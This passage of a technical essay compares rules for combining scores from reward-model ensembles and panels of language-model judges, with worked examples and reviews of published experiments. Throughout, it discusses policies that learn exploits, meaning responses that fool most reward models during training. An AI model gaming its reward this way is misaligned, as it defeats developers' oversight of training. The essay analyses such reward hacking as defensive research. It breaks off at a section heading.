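
Judging by its scores alone, four of about 2.0 and one of −1.5, Response C could be either a good response or an exploit. The odds depend on how common exploits are.

Suppose that an exploit gets past each member with probability 0.8, that each member wrongly gives a good response a low score with probability 0.02, and that members err independently. Four high scores and one low one are then more likely from an exploit than from a good response by a factor of

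(0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (0.98⁴ × 0.02) = 4.4.

Multiplying the prior odds of an exploit by this factor gives the posterior odds. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of low scores.

| Low scores out of five | Factor | Chance of an exploit if 5% of responses are exploits | Chance if 30% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 54 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

When 5% of responses are exploits, a lone low score is probably a mistake, but two low scores probably aren't. The second-lowest score suits this case because it ignores one low score and responds to two. When 30% are exploits, even one low score is probably right, which favours the minimum. The median ignores two low scores in both cases, although two are strong evidence. Two low scores are also strong evidence in larger ensembles. Hahami and colleagues illustrate pessimism with a ten-member ensemble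 in which eight members score a suspect response high and two flag it. At the rates above, that response has an even chance of being an exploit when only 5% of all responses are exploits.

The better choice depends on how much C could gain or lose, as well as on the chance p that it is an exploit. If C's true value is 2.0 when member 5 is wrong and −1.5 when member 5 is right, its expected value is 2.0 − 3.5p. Response A is worth 1.0, so C is better only while p is below about 0.29, which means exploits make up less than about 8% of responses.

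Before training, exploits may be well below that level. Optimisation raises their share because it favours high-scoring outputs, so the case for giving weight to the one model that disagrees grows as training proceeds. A rule that works early in training may therefore be the wrong one later.

The two error rates are invented, but they aren't far from measured ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of feedback on incorrect student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. These were ordinary mistakes, not exploits, and a policy trained against the judges should find responses that get past them more often.

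Such lopsided error rates favour letting a minority of judges reject feedback. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote caught 19% of the invalid feedback, while letting any four of the 14 judges veto a piece of feedback caught 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. In a reward ensemble, this is equivalent to taking the fourth-lowest score. They needed human labels to find that four worked best.

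The weak assumption is that the judges err independently. Four of them rejected the same piece of valid feedback 4.5% of the time, but independent errors would have produced this well under 1% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that highly accurate judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent.

Dependence between members can make a lone dissenter much weaker evidence of an exploit. Suppose half of all exploits fool every member and the other half fool each member with probability 0.6, which keeps the overall rate at 0.8. More exploits then have no dissenter at all, and the factor for one low score falls from 4.4 to 1.4. If 30% of responses are exploits, the chance that a response with one low score is an exploit falls from 0.66 to 0.38.

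### A member that knows something the others don't

The calculation assumes the members are interchangeable, which is reasonable for five copies of one model trained with different seeds but wrong when one member is a specialist. Suppose the exploits are unsafe responses and member 5 was trained on safety data. Each of the four general members gives an exploit a wrong high score with probability 0.95, but member 5 does so with probability only 0.1. Each member still gives a good response a wrong low score 2% of the time, and 5% of responses are exploits.

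If only member 5 gives a low score, the chance of an exploit is then 68%. If only one of the general members does, the chance is 1%, because member 5 would almost certainly have scored an exploit low too. The sorted scores are identical in the two cases, so the median discards the low score both times, the minimum returns it both times, and each rule gets one case wrong.

Judges seem to have specialities. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical questions, using one language model at a time as the judge. Among the single judges they compared by theme, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the best policy on emergency referrals and communication, and GPT-4o-mini produced the best on hedging and on tasks involving data. They also warn that withholding disputed responses from training could remove the cases in which only one judge correctly flagged a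 safety problem.

A developer who knows which member is the specialist can keep its score out of the trimming, for example by taking the median of the general members' scores and then using the lower of that median and the specialist's score. For C, this gives −1.5 if member 5 is the specialist. If member 1 is the specialist, it gives 1.95, the median of the other four scores, and member 5's low score has almost no effect. This method relies on the specialist being accurate, because a mistaken score from it becomes the reward whenever that score is below the general members' median.

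### Ties and lost gradient

Discarding scores can also leave the policy with no reward signal. GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group of responses, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward contributes zero gradient when all the rewards in a group are equal. If training uses a KL penalty, only that penalty still moves the policy.

Exact ties are mainly a problem when language models are the judges, because they give pass or fail verdicts or whole-number ratings. The aggregation rule then determines how many distinct rewards remain. Suppose five judges give independent pass or fail verdicts on a group of eight responses. Each judge passes each of the four better responses 90% of the time and each of the four worse ones 70% of the time.

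| Rule | Possible rewards | Better response scores higher than a worse one | The two tie | Groups of eight with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 66% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| Mean of the middle three | 4 | 45% | 51% | 6% |
| Median | 2 | 16% | 83% | 47% |
| Minimum | 2 | 49% | 44% | 1% |

Nearly every response gets a majority of passes, so the median gives all eight responses the same reward in almost half of the groups, and the signal from those groups is lost. The minimum loses far fewer groups because a single fail lowers the reward. When most verdicts are fails, the minimum loses more groups than the median. With pass rates of 30% and 10%, it gives all eight responses a reward of 0 in 99% of groups, while the median's share stays at 47%.

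Ties are common in practice even with a single judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models on medical and scientific questions with a judge that marked each response against a list of criteria. Depending on the judge and how they prompted it, 26% to 69% of the pairs within a group had equal rewards, and in 3% to 39% of groups all rewards were equal. The tie rate also depends on the questions and criteria. With groups of the same size, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports ties in 5.8% of pairs on medical questions and 20.6% on scientific ones.

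Finer-grained scores help even when they are no more accurate. When the same researchers replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, ties became rarer in all eight of their settings. The trained models scored higher with the ratings in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 that used the stronger judge. But that judge's ratings agreed less with the reference labels than its true-or-false verdicts did.

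Even a fine scale can produce many ties if the judge uses few of its values. The main judge in Landesberg's study could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. In direct comparisons, it picked a response in 98% of the pairs that it had tied but the reference labels had not, and its pick was the better one 78.5% of the time. Best-of-n has to break such ties at random. Averaging several judges' scores can recover some of the lost signal because the mean can fall between whole numbers, whereas the median of an odd number of whole-number scores is always a whole number.

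Rewards that are nearly equal cause a different problem. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives that if the algorithm only subtracts the group's average, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the spread of the rewards. Dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the gradient's size but amplifies noise along with real differences. If a combining rule compresses the rewards of eight responses into the range 0.99 to 1.01, that group then affects the policy as strongly as one with rewards from 0 to 2.

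## Combining scores on several attributes, and rankings

The rules so far combine single numbers. Some reward models, and many language models used as judges, give each response several scores, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Sorting is then not enough to identify the outlier, because one member's scores can be ordinary on every attribute but unlike any other member's as a combination. Depth therefore matters more here than for single numbers, where it only gives their order from the middle outwards.

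### Ordinary scores, odd combination

Suppose five members score one response for helpfulness and correctness on a scale from 0 to 5. Members 1 to 4 differ in how strict they are, but each gives both attributes the same score. Member 5 is faulty.

| Attribute | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Correctness | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

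Member 5 is unusual because it gives both a 5 for helpfulness and a 1 for correctness. Checking each attribute separately misses this, because member 4 also gives a 5 for helpfulness and member 1 also gives a 1 for correctness.

The four sound members centre on (3, 3). Taking the median of each attribute gives (4, 2), and averaging the middle three scores on each attribute gives (3.67, 2.33). The plain mean, (3.4, 2.6), is closer to (3, 3) than either, so trimming each attribute separately is less accurate here than not trimming.

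With two attributes, halfspace depth uses half-planes instead of half-lines. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the members' vectors in any half-plane that contains the point. A line can separate (5, 1) from the other four vectors, so (5, 1) has a depth of 1/5. A line can also separate (1, 1) or (5, 5), the ends of the sound members' line, from the rest, so each of them has a depth of 1/5 too. The vectors (2, 2) and (4, 4) have a depth of 2/5. Discarding the vectors with a depth below 2/5 leaves these two, which average (3, 3).

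### Three medians for vectors

The **coordinate-wise median** takes the ordinary median of each attribute. It takes very little computation, and rescaling or shifting one attribute's scores changes that attribute's median in the same way without affecting the others. But it can return a combination that differs greatly from every member's scores. If three members score a response (5, 5, 1), (5, 1, 5) and (1, 5, 5) on three attributes, each gives one attribute a very low score, but the coordinate-wise median is a perfect (5, 5, 5).

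The **geometric median** is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the members' vectors. For the three members who each found a fault, it is (3.67, 3.67, 3.67). With two or more attributes it has no general formula, so Acharya and colleagues compute it with a method that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937:

1. Start at the mean of the vectors.
2. Measure the distance from the current point to each vector.
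3. Give each vector a weight of 1 divided by its distance, with a small lower limit on the distance to avoid dividing by zero.
4. Move to the weighted mean.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the point barely moves.

In the two-attribute example, the iteration starts at the mean, (3.4, 2.6), which is 2.88, 1.52, 1.52, 2.88 and 2.26 away from members 1 to 5. The first step moves the point to (3.36, 2.64), and it settles at (3.35, 2.65), only slightly better than the mean. Member 5's vector is 2.83 away from (3, 3), the same distance as those of members 1 and 4, so a method based on distance has no basis for treating it as the outlier.

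Acharya and colleagues prefer the geometric median because it uses all the attributes jointly. Their illustration has three judges close to (2.5, 2.5) and a fourth at (0, 5). The coordinate-wise median would also stay among the three sound judges here, since 0 is the lowest score on one attribute and 5 the highest on the other. The two medians diverge when the sound members are spread out, as in the table above.

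The geometric median also depends on the units. If correctness ran from 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 5, the geometric median in the example would be (2, 20), or (2, 2) on the old scale, because differences in correctness would dominate every distance. So developers have to put the attributes, as well as the members, on comparable scales before computing it.

The **Tukey median**, or halfspace median, is the deepest point. Often a region shares the greatest depth, and *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (Liu, Zuo and Wang, 2016) defines the median as the average of that region. In the example, every point between (2, 2) and (4, 4) has a depth of 2/5, so the Tukey median is (3, 3) and member 5 has no influence on it.

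The Tukey median doesn't depend on the units used for each attribute. It is affine equivariant, which means that any invertible linear change of the attributes, such as replacing correctness with the sum of correctness and helpfulness, changes the median in the same way. Acharya and colleagues say the geometric median is also affine equivariant, but their proof covers only rotations, reflections and shifts.

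They reject the Tukey median because they say it takes a prohibitive amount of computation for five or more attributes. The hardness result they cite applies when the number of attributes can grow without limit. When the number of attributes d is fixed and at least three, exact algorithms take a number of steps roughly proportional to n^(d−1) for n ensemble members. With five members and five attributes, n^(d−1) is 625, so the computation is trivial compared with running a reward model.

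### Too few members for depth

The more serious problem with the Tukey median is that a typical ensemble has too few members for it. Three vectors that don't lie on one line form a triangle. Every point inside the triangle has a depth of 1/3 and every point outside it has a depth of 0, so the Tukey median, the average of all the points in the triangle, is the mean of the three vectors. The same happens with d attributes and at most d + 1 members if their vectors are affinely independent. An ensemble scoring five attributes needs at least seven members before their halfspace depths can differ.

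The breakdown points reflect this. The table assumes that no three of the sound members' vectors lie on a line.

| | Coordinate-wise | Geometric | Tukey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result in the example | (4, 2) | (3.35, 2.65) | (3, 3) |
| Breakdown point, 3 members, 2 or more attributes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Breakdown point, 5 members, 2 attributes | 3/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Changes that carry over to the result | rescaling any attribute | rotations and shifts | any invertible linear change |

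The coordinate-wise and geometric medians have a breakdown point of 1/2 for any number of attributes, like the ordinary median. The Tukey median reaches 1/2 only for a single attribute, although Acharya and colleagues give that figure for any dimension. *When does the Tukey Median work?* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) gives its breakdown point for very large samples under different conditions. In general it is 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of attributes. It rises to 1/3 if the sound data are symmetric about a centre in every direction and the wrong points are added to them. If the data are symmetric but the wrong points replace sound ones, as happens when a member of an ensemble fails, it is 1/3 for two attributes and 1/4 for three or more.

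Their example for 1/4 starts with four points at the corners of a flat square, whose Tukey median is the centre. Lifting one corner out of the plane turns the square into a tetrahedron, and every point inside a tetrahedron has a depth of 1/4. As that corner moves away, the set of medians grows without limit. Liu and colleagues add that the familiar 1/3 is a limit for infinitely many symmetric observations, and that the exact figure in finite samples depends on the number of attributes.

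Breakdown points count failures, but on a bounded scale it also matters how far a few failures can move the result. Acharya and colleagues use a lemma by Stanislav Minsker: if all but a share α of the vectors lie within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median lies within

r × (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α).

This guarantee is 1.03r with one wrong member out of five, 1.34r with two out of five, and 1.15r with one out of three. The corresponding guarantee for the coordinate-wise median is r√d, or 2.24r for five attributes, because every attribute can be off by r at once.

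Training a policy still requires a single number as the reward, and the result can change depending on whether the attributes are weighted before or after the members' scores are combined. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and correctness 0.2. Weighting first gives the five members totals of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 4.2, with a median of 4.0. Combining the members' score vectors first and then weighting gives 3.6 with the coordinate-wise median, 3.21 with the geometric median and 3.0 with the Tukey median. The mean gives 3.24 in either order.

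### RoPoLL's model and its guarantees

Acharya and colleagues use the geometric median to combine the scores of a panel of language-model judges, which they call RoPoLL. They analyze it with a model of failure that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, in which judge i fails on each response with probability αᵢ. A judge that fails can report any scores, while the others report the true scores plus light-tailed noise that averages zero.

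Under this model the expected error of the mean is

(1/N) Σ αᵢ × (average failed score − truth),

where N is the number of judges. Adding judges doesn't help if the failed scores can be arbitrarily far off. On a fixed rating scale they can't be, provided that the software rejects scores outside it.

For the geometric median, the error is at most

(1 − α − β)/√(1 − 2α − 2β) × σ × [C₁√d + √(log(2(1 − α)/β)/c)]

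with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2). Here α is the average failure rate, σ measures the noise, C₁ and c are constants, and β is a margin that can take any positive value below 1/2 − α. The square bracket times σ is a radius that probably contains most of the judges' vectors, and the fraction in front comes from Minsker's lemma.

This guarantee is weak for small panels. With three judges, β is below 1/2 even if no judge ever fails, so the stated probability never exceeds 31%. A second version allows for correlated judges, but Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that its probability bound is uninformative for panels of three.

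They also prove a lower bound. No method of combining the scores can guarantee an average error below a constant times

σ × [√(d/N) + α/(1 − α)].

Adding judges does not remove the second term, because failed scores can make two different true vectors produce exactly the same distribution of scores. With normally distributed noise and a 30% failure rate, this can happen to vectors 1.13σ apart. The paper describes the two bounds as matching on the first term, √(d/N), but its upper bound contains no term that shrinks as N grows.

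### RoPoLL's experiments

The experiments used three benchmarks and 13 judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. HelpSteer 2 supplied 1,000 responses that people had rated on five attributes, and UltraFeedback supplied 1,000 that GPT-4 had rated on four. For HelpSteer 3, the target was a single number for the strength of preference between two responses. When each of three judges gives only one number, the geometric and coordinate-wise medians are identical, so only the first two benchmarks can show a difference between them.

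Acharya and colleagues formed four panels of three judges and replaced up to 50% of each judge's scores with wrong ones. They measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE) against the reference ratings.

| Injected scores | Geometric median against the mean | Coordinate-wise against geometric |
|---|---|---|
| None | error up to 6.4% higher, typically 0.9% | not a main comparison |
| All zeros | within 0.3 | close |
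| Truth mirrored on the scale | within 0.3 | close |
| Each attribute randomly at its minimum or maximum | lower error at every rate from 10% | higher error |
| Far outside the scale, heavy-tailed | error 10 to 1,000 times lower | close |
| Truth plus moderate noise | mean slightly better | all three rules improve |

The geometric median has its clearest advantage over both alternatives when scores are corrupted with random extreme values. At a corruption rate of 30% on HelpSteer 2, a panel of three judges with 38 billion parameters in total had an RMSE of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The largest single judge, with 675 billion parameters, had an RMSE of 1.55. Much of the panel's advantage over the single judge comes from having three judges, since even their mean did better than the single judge, which had no others to offset its wrong scores.

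The most dramatic figures are less informative. With heavy-tailed errors at a rate of 40% on HelpSteer 2, the mean had an RMSE of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2. The ratings run only from 0 to 4, so an RMSE of 9.2 makes the geometric median useless too. At that error rate, two or more of the three judges are wrong on 35% of responses, which is past the breakdown point of any median. Clipping the scores to the scale would have removed the huge errors before any rule was applied.

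The mean keeps up with the medians when the wrong scores are zeros or mirrored because all the failed judges then give a response the same wrong scores. If two of three judges fail, either median returns exactly those wrong scores, while the mean still gives the right scores a third of the weight. If the sound judges are exactly right, the mean has a larger average squared error than either median when fewer than one judgement in six is wrong, and a smaller one above that rate. At 30%, its squared error is about a quarter lower than that of either median.

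The geometric median helps against bias, but the test with moderate noise showed no such benefit against imprecision. The injected scores in that test were centred on the truth with a standard deviation of 0.8, and they made every rule more accurate, presumably because they were better than the judges' own scores.

The error fell sharply when the number of judges rose from one to three, but adding a fourth made little difference. Acharya and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between judges' scores, which averaged 0.49 on the two HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. But scores also correlate when judges are both right, so these figures overstate how much their errors overlap.

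All of these results concern errors injected at random and at a fixed rate, regardless of the response's content. Acharya and colleagues did not train a policy against the panel. Such training would favor responses that two of the three judges overrate together, so the double failures that were rare in these tests would become common. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step is a test with naturally occurring failures on an alignment task.

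### Dropping whole rankings

Each member can also rank all the candidates for a prompt, and depth can measure how central a whole ranking is. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (Goibert, Clémençon and colleagues, 2022) defines the depth of a ranking as the largest possible distance between two rankings minus that ranking's average distance to the rankings in the data. The paper's main distance is Kendall's tau, the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders.

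Suppose five members rank four candidates, W, X, Y and Z, from best to worst. Four candidates make six pairs, so the largest possible distance is 6. The averages below include each ranking's distance of 0 to itself.

| Member | Ranking | Average distance | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W X Y Z | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | W X Z Y | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | W X Y Z | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 4 | X W Y Z | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | X Z Y W | 2.8 | 3.2 |

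A Borda count adds up each candidate's positions, and the lowest total wins. Three of the five members rank W above X, but X wins over all five with 8 against 9 for W, because member 5 ranks W last. A depth cut-off of 4 drops member 5's ranking, and W then wins with 5 against 7 for X.

Goibert and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with very many rankings, an adversary must add more rankings to shift this depth-trimmed Borda count than to shift the plain one. They also describe a version without a fixed cut-off, which drops the least central rankings until the majority preferences contain no cycles. In a simulation with 10,000 sound rankings of 12 items and 2,000 hostile ones, this version removed mainly hostile rankings and produced a much more accurate consensus. It would drop nothing in the small example, because the majority preferences there already form a consistent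 order, W X Y Z. A developer who can compare every pair of candidates by majority would get W in that example without trimming.

Like any method based on ranks, ranking depth needs no common scale but ignores the margins between candidates. Member 5's ranking would look just as unusual if that member had scored all four candidates almost equally.

A consensus ranking is fragile when candidates are close. In *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) give a four-item example in which altering less than 5% of the distribution of rankings could reverse more than half of the pairs in the median ranking. They recommend allowing ties between similar items. An ensemble could do the same by treating candidates as tied when a member's scores for them differ by less than that member's usual error.

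Trimming a ranking removes a member for the entire prompt, whereas trimming scores removes it for one response. With rankings, the same members score every candidate, so no candidate gains from being scored by a different set. But a member that is badly wrong about one candidate is either removed for all the others too or, more often, kept for all of them. If a member's flaw lifts one bad response from last place to first among 16 candidates, only 15 of the 120 pairs change order, which could easily be hidden by ordinary disagreement between members. Ranking depth is therefore better at finding a member that has failed on a whole prompt than at finding a single response that exploits it.

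The Borda count limits the damage in that case even without trimming. If one member of an ensemble of five ranks the bad response first out of 16 and the other four rank it last, its average position is 13th, however high the first member's score. The risk remains when several members share the flaw, because neither their rankings nor their score vectors then look unusual.

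## What experiments comparing the rules have found

In the earlier calculations, which assume independent, normally distributed errors, the mean is best at picking good responses, the median is second and the minimum is last. The order reverses when the rules are ranked by how many ensemble members a policy must fool. Only experiments can show which effect is larger with real reward models, and few researchers have compared the rules directly.

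Coste and colleagues argued early for pessimistic rules, in 2023. At about the same time, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean, the median and the minimum and found the minimum inferior. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules in August 2026. The Wasserstein study by Wang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, used ensembles only as baselines for its own method. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) did the same. The table separates best-of-n selection from training.

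| Study | Rules reported for selection | Rules reported for training |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | mean, minimum, uncertainty-weighted | mean, minimum, uncertainty-weighted |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | mean, median, minimum, mean minus standard deviation | mean, median, mean minus standard deviation |
| Afrin and Shihab | mean, minimum, uncertainty-weighted and three others | none |
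| Wang and colleagues | none | mean, uncertainty-weighted |
| Liu and colleagues | none | one ensemble baseline |

### The early case for pessimism

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They sampled two responses to each of 46,000 prompts and used the gold model to label the better one. In one version of the data, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement between human annotators. All five members of an ensemble were trained on the same labels, including the wrong ones. The members had 44 million parameters in the main experiments, and 7 million or 1.3 billion in others.

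In best-of-n selection at n = 12,500 with correct labels, combining the ensemble's scores by the mean, the minimum or the uncertainty-weighted rule gave a final gold score about 30% higher than using a single reward model. With mislabelled pairs, the improvement was about 75%. The only difference between the rules was that, with mislabelled pairs, the gold score eventually fell as n grew under the mean but not under the other two.

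Coste and colleagues also counted how often each rule's final response had a higher gold score than the response obtained with a single member. The table gives these win rates for ensembles trained with 25% label noise.

| Optimisation | Size of each member | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
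| Best-of-12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The minimum had a win rate of 58.3% in best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter members and 57.9% in PPO with the smallest members. In best-of-n, the mean provides most of the benefit of an ensemble, and the fall in its gold score hardly affects its win rate. In PPO, the mean of the smallest members was barely better than a single member, while both pessimistic rules were clearly better. The PPO win rates vary by three to four percentage points depending on which single member is the opponent, so the gaps of seven and eight points are fairly convincing, but the one-point gap between the two pessimistic rules is not.

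In PPO with no KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced the fall in the gold score caused by over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the fall without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop the fall, and a penalty that large considerably lowered its final gold score. With noisy labels, the mean reached its best final score at a coefficient of 0.1, ten times the best coefficient for the other rules. Coste and colleagues chose these coefficients using the gold score, which a developer training on human preferences would not have.

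Performance under the ensemble methods also remained stable in a longer run of 10,000 PPO steps instead of the usual 3,000, with noisy labels and the small penalty. The methods still helped when 35% of the pairs were mislabelled. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little.

The variance in scores across members may help explain why the rules differ in training. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when PPO maximised the mean, but only to about 1.2 times when PPO maximised the uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.1. Unlike the uncertainty-weighted rule, the mean let the policy exploit disagreement among members. The experiments did not include the median, which would have blocked responses that only a minority of members overrated.

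### A comparison that includes the median

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels instead of labels from a gold model. Their reward models were T5 language models in three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). Each ensemble had five members, which differed either in the random seed for pretraining or only in the seed for fine-tuning. The two tasks with preference labels were summarising Reddit posts and writing a helpful assistant's next reply. In a third task, the reward models judged whether summaries of news articles were factually accurate, and ensembles improved the trained policies only slightly.

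The table gives the results of best-of-n selection for the ensembles with different pretraining seeds. A larger T5 model, trained on the same human labels, judged whether each selected response was better than one from the starting policy.

| Task | Size | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, n = 64 | base | 72.1% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% | 68.5% |
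| Summaries, n = 64 | large | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Summaries, n = 64 | XL | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, n = 32 | base | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 72.7% |
| Dialogue, n = 32 | large | 79.2% | 77.9% | 78.4% | 77.6% | 75.9% |
| Dialogue, n = 32 | XL | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 77.9% |

In five of the six rows, the mean comes first and the minimum comes last of the four ensemble rules, behind the median. The calculation for independent, normal errors predicts this order. The exception is the summarisation task with the smallest ensemble members, where both pessimistic rules beat the mean and the median is last.

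In the rows where the median beats the minimum, it leads by only 0.5 to 0.8 points, or five to eight prompts in a thousand. Using an ensemble at all matters more, since even the minimum beats a single model in every row. But the choice of rule isn't always negligible. On the dialogue task with XL members, using the minimum instead of the mean loses 2.4 of the 3.7 points gained from the ensemble.

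Ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds gained less. With XL members on the summarisation task, the mean of such an ensemble won 87.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% when the members had different pretraining seeds. The minimum also went from trailing the median on that task to leading it, by 0.1 points with XL members and 0.4 with large ones. On the dialogue task the median stayed ahead, and with base members the minimum won 72.5% of the time, slightly less than a single model.

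Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies with PPO at several strengths of KL penalty, but their tables of training results leave out the minimum. The next table gives the larger T5 model's average reward at the weakest penalty for which they list all three sizes, again for ensembles with different pretraining seeds.

| Task and penalty | Size | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Single model |
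|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 0.01 | base | −0.82 | −0.96 | −0.87 | −1.78 |
| Summaries, 0.01 | large | 2.04 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 1.43 |
| Summaries, 0.01 | XL | 2.37 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 1.73 |
| Dialogue, 0.025 | base | 1.22 | 0.64 | 1.17 | −0.35 |
| Dialogue, 0.025 | large | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.51 |
| Dialogue, 0.025 | XL | 2.55 | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.32 |

The median is ahead of the mean in two rows and slightly behind in four. With XL members on the summarisation task, the median was ahead at each of the three weakest penalties, by 0.03 to 0.12. These are single values without error bars, and the leading rule varies between settings, so the two are best treated as tied. All three rules did much better than a single model wherever that model over-optimised badly.

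Subtracting the standard deviation did not help consistently either. On the dialogue task with base members, it gave about half the reward of the plain mean when the members had different pretraining, but a reward of 0.24 compared with 0.04 for the mean when they shared their pretraining.

The most worrying result for the median comes from an ensemble of base members that shared their pretraining. When the policy was trained to write summaries at a penalty of 0.01, it scored −1.94 under the median, −1.31 under the mean and −1.78 under a single model, so the median gave no protection even compared with using one model. This is only one run, but it fits the earlier argument that the median fails when most members share a flaw.

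Ensembles did not eliminate over-optimisation in these experiments. When the ensemble took the median of base members with different pretraining seeds, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's reward for summaries from −0.32 to −0.87. With XL members, the same change raised it from 2.03 to 2.43. The trained policies showed more over-optimisation under the second evaluator, the general language model, than under the T5 evaluator, so the rewards in the table may overstate how well all of the rules perform.

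### Why the two studies disagree about the minimum

In selection, Coste and colleagues found the minimum at least as good as the mean, while Eisenstein and colleagues usually found it worse. The results conflict less than this suggests, because Coste and colleagues mostly compare ensembles with single models, and their three rules had win rates within half a point of each other in selection with 44-million-parameter members. Their strongest evidence for pessimism comes from training, where Eisenstein and colleagues report no results for the minimum.

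The amount of search is probably the most important difference. By the standard formula, n = 64 corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats and n = 32 to at most 2.5, compared with 8.4 for n = 12,500. Light search finds few extreme errors in the mean, so the minimum's extra noise does more harm than its protection prevents. Coste and colleagues say that even their search was too short to reveal much over-optimisation unless they added label noise.

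Going from 64 candidates to 12,500 is a 195-fold increase. If each member's error had the power-law tail t⁻² used earlier, the largest error among the candidates would grow about 14-fold under the mean and about 1.7-fold under the minimum. With normal tails, the largest error would grow about 1.5-fold under both, so the extra search would give the minimum no relative advantage.

The PPO results are harder to compare. Coste and colleagues' runs extend to 150 on their KL scale, but they estimate the divergence by averaging half the squared logarithm of the probability ratio. If they applied that formula to whole responses, a reading of 150 would mean a divergence of at most √300, or about 17 nats, because an average can't exceed the root of the average square. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each penalty and compared the end points, whereas Coste and colleagues followed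 the scores during shorter runs. A policy that Coste and colleagues would call stable after 3,000 steps might still change with more training.

Label noise also favours pessimistic rules. Mislabelling a fixed share of pairs can reverse an obvious comparison as easily as a close one, whereas human annotators disagree mostly about close ones. Ensemble members trained on reversed obvious comparisons can make large errors, and Coste and colleagues found that the variance across their members started much higher with noisy labels. In their best-of-n experiment, the mean did not over-optimise without the noise, so that result too gave no reason to prefer the minimum.

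The source of the labels affects how fairly an experiment can evaluate the minimum. In the synthetic setup, the gold model both produced the labels and scored the results, so its scores were correct by definition. When only one member correctly gave a bad response a low score, the minimum used that score and did better in the evaluation. The T5 evaluator, however, could share the members' flaws. If the evaluator and four members overrate long summaries but the fifth member doesn't, the minimum gives those summaries low scores and does worse in the evaluation as a result. Human judges might have ranked the rules differently.

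Member size also explains part of the pattern. The minimum beat the mean in only one row, which used the smallest members and the summarisation task, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance is a bigger problem there. The main ensembles of Coste and colleagues had members only a fifth of that size. But small members cannot be the whole explanation, because the minimum lost with base members on the dialogue task, and the uncertainty-weighted rule still led the mean by almost seven points in PPO with members of 1.3 billion parameters.

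The source of variation among ensemble members also differed between experiments. Coste and colleagues' members shared their pretraining, as did those of the T5 ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In the summarisation task, when an XL member picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 above an average summary. Members with the same pretraining scored that pick 1.96 above average, and members with different pretraining scored it 1.68 above. Because members that share pretraining agree more closely, their minimum is closer to their mean, and taking it does less harm. It also protects less, because the other members are more likely to share the error of the one being exploited. On the same task, with XL members, the minimum trailed the mean by 0.5 points for different fine-tuning seeds and 1.7 for different pretraining seeds.

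No experiment varied these factors one at a time across both setups, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. But the results suggest that a developer choosing among a few dozen responses with good reward models can use the mean, and that the minimum is justified only when the search is heavy or the labels are poor.

### Six rules on mathematics problems

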